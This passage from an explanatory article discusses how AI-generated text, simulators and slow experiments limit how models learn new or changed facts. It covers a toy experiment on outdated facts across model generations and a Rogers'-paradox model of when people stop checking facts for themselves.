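| Laboratory result | New measurements | Weeks to years | Laboratories use the same faulty method |
| Observational result | Data on events that nobody controls | Often years | The same hidden cause affects every dataset |

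Simulation is fast and gives a clear answer, so a model could try thousands of aircraft wing designs and learn from the results. The simulator can correct a popular mistake about wings, but not a mistake in accepted physics, because it is built on that physics. Training against it would make the model agree more closely with whatever theory the simulator contains, just as the biased verifier pulled estimates towards the centre of its own range.

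Laboratory measurements can contradict accepted theory, but a single experiment is rarely enough to overturn it. Suppose scientists give an unorthodox claim a 1% chance of being true. With the error rates from the earlier example of publication bias, one positive result raises the probability to 14%. A second independent result raises it to 72%, and a third to 98%. If all three laboratories use the same contaminated material, the second and third results add very little evidence.

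Accepted beliefs are hardest to overturn in observational fields, such as much of economics and epidemiology, where researchers often can't repeat the event or assign people to groups at random. If healthier people are more likely to take a vitamin, study after study may find that the vitamin improves health, and more studies won't remove the error. A model that proposed the correct explanation would have no quick way to show that it was right, and a reward based on agreement with published studies would penalize it.

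### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI makes it easier to generate hypotheses, but not necessarily to test them. A model can write a hundred hypotheses in minutes, while a single experiment may take months, so untested ideas can easily accumulate.

Popularity can also influence which hypotheses in such a backlog get tested. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 generated hypotheses and can test only 20. If it asks a model to rank them by plausibility, a hypothesis that contradicts accepted views will probably rank too low to be tested. The ranking then works like a likelihood filter, even though the experiments are independent of the model.

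Ranking hypotheses by plausibility is still a sensible way to allocate most of a laboratory's budget, since most unlikely ideas are wrong. The laboratory could reserve a few tests for hypotheses that would change accepted beliefs the most if true. It could also start with hypotheses that are cheap to test, whatever their rank.

### When facts change

A theorem stays proven, as djbinder points out, but many other facts change. A drug gets a new warning, a city elects a new mayor, or a better measurement replaces an old one. Even a perfect copy of a statement can therefore become false, so copying causes a problem separate from the loss of rare words.

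Le tested this with the 2,000 invented people and their home cities described earlier. Each person moved to another city with probability $u$ between generations. The fresh text always gave the current city, and the previous model wrote the rest. A fact could therefore be right, missing or outdated. The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. The figures in brackets are the shares of people for whom the model gave a former city.

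| Chance of moving per generation | Restarting from the pretrained model | Carrying parameters forward | Only fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 5% | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

The models that carried their parameters forward retained more facts, including more outdated ones. Their accuracy fell about four times as fast as that of the models that restarted, but it was still higher even when 40% of people moved in each generation. At that rate of movement and with only 10% fresh text, they gave a former city for 20% of people and the current one for 9%.

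New topics caused much less trouble than changed facts. When Le replaced the subject matter of the fresh text in every generation, the models lacked some new words but did not give false answers in their place. The problem is therefore likely to be worse in fields where new findings contradict old ones than in fields where they mostly add to them. This experiment used a small model and one very simple kind of fact, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform.

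### Who pays to find out

Fresh text has to come from someone who learned what is true now, and people may stop doing that if they can ask a model instead. Le bases an account of this on a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988. In Rogers' model, some people put effort into learning the best behaviour for themselves, while others copy someone. Copying spreads because it takes no effort. But as more people copy, fewer notice when the world changes, and copied behaviour is more often out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners. At that point, the population is no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

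Le replaces the person being copied with a language model. Each fact changes with probability $u$ between one model and the next. A correct answer is worth 1, and finding it out for oneself costs $c$. People who do so are always right, while those who ask the model pay nothing and are right with probability $a_t$, the model's accuracy. Everyone then writes down what they believe, and the next model learns from it. The accuracy of the next model is

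$$a_{t+1} = (1-u)\,\big[f + (1-f)\,\sigma\, a_t\big]$$

Here $f$ is the share of the training text that comes from people who found out for themselves, and $\sigma$ is the chance that copying preserves a fact. The factor $1-u$ is the chance that the fact hasn't changed by the time someone asks.

People who find out for themselves gain $1-c$ on average, and people who ask gain $a_t$. If the model's accuracy is above $1-c$, more people ask, less fresh text reaches the next model, and accuracy falls. If it is below $1-c$, people go back to finding out for themselves and accuracy rises. As long as some people do each, it settles at

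$$a^* = 1-c$$

With perfect copying ($\sigma = 1$), the share of fresh text at that point is

$$f^* = \frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

Suppose that 5% of facts change between models and finding out costs 0.3. The model's accuracy settles at 70%, and the share of fresh text is $0.05 \times 0.7 / (0.3 \times 0.95)$, or about 12%. If people write all the text, 12% of them find out for themselves. If models directly write 30% of it, the figure is 17.5%, because the human contribution is diluted. The cost of finding out makes a large difference:

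| Cost of finding out | Accuracy of the model | Share of fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 4% |

If the model is right, chatbots should end up least reliable in the fields where finding out what is true is most expensive. Checking a claim is often slow in those fields too.

This version assumes that the model gives each answer as often as that answer appears in its training text. Le also simulated a model that always gives the most common answer. When a fact changes, it keeps giving the old answer until statements of the new one outnumber statements of the old. In the example, this model needed 32% fresh text instead of 12% for its accuracy to settle at 70%, so more people have to keep finding out the answer for themselves.

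The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out. When Le spread costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with models writing 30% of the text, accuracy settled at 81%. The average benefit was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model, and most of the gain went to people with high costs.

Other assumptions are harder to relax. People in Le's model know how accurate the chatbot is and act accordingly. If they all overestimated its accuracy by ten percentage points, that accuracy would settle at 60% in the example instead of 70%, and the share of fresh text would fall from 12% to 8%. Le also assumes that people who investigate are always right, which is far from true in fields where many findings fail to replicate. Nobody has tested the equilibrium with real users.

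Low-cost checking makes the outcome much better. Suppose people can check the model's answer against the world at a cost of 0.05, and work out the answer themselves only when the model is wrong. What they write is then correct, and in the example the model's accuracy settles at about 93%. Le proves that this outcome is stable as long as checking costs less than $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 here.

In Le's account only people add new knowledge, but in mathematics models now do so too. A proof that Lean accepts is as good as fresh data for training the next model, even if no person helped write it. A model's hypothesis about a disease doesn't become knowledge until someone has funded and run an experiment to test it.
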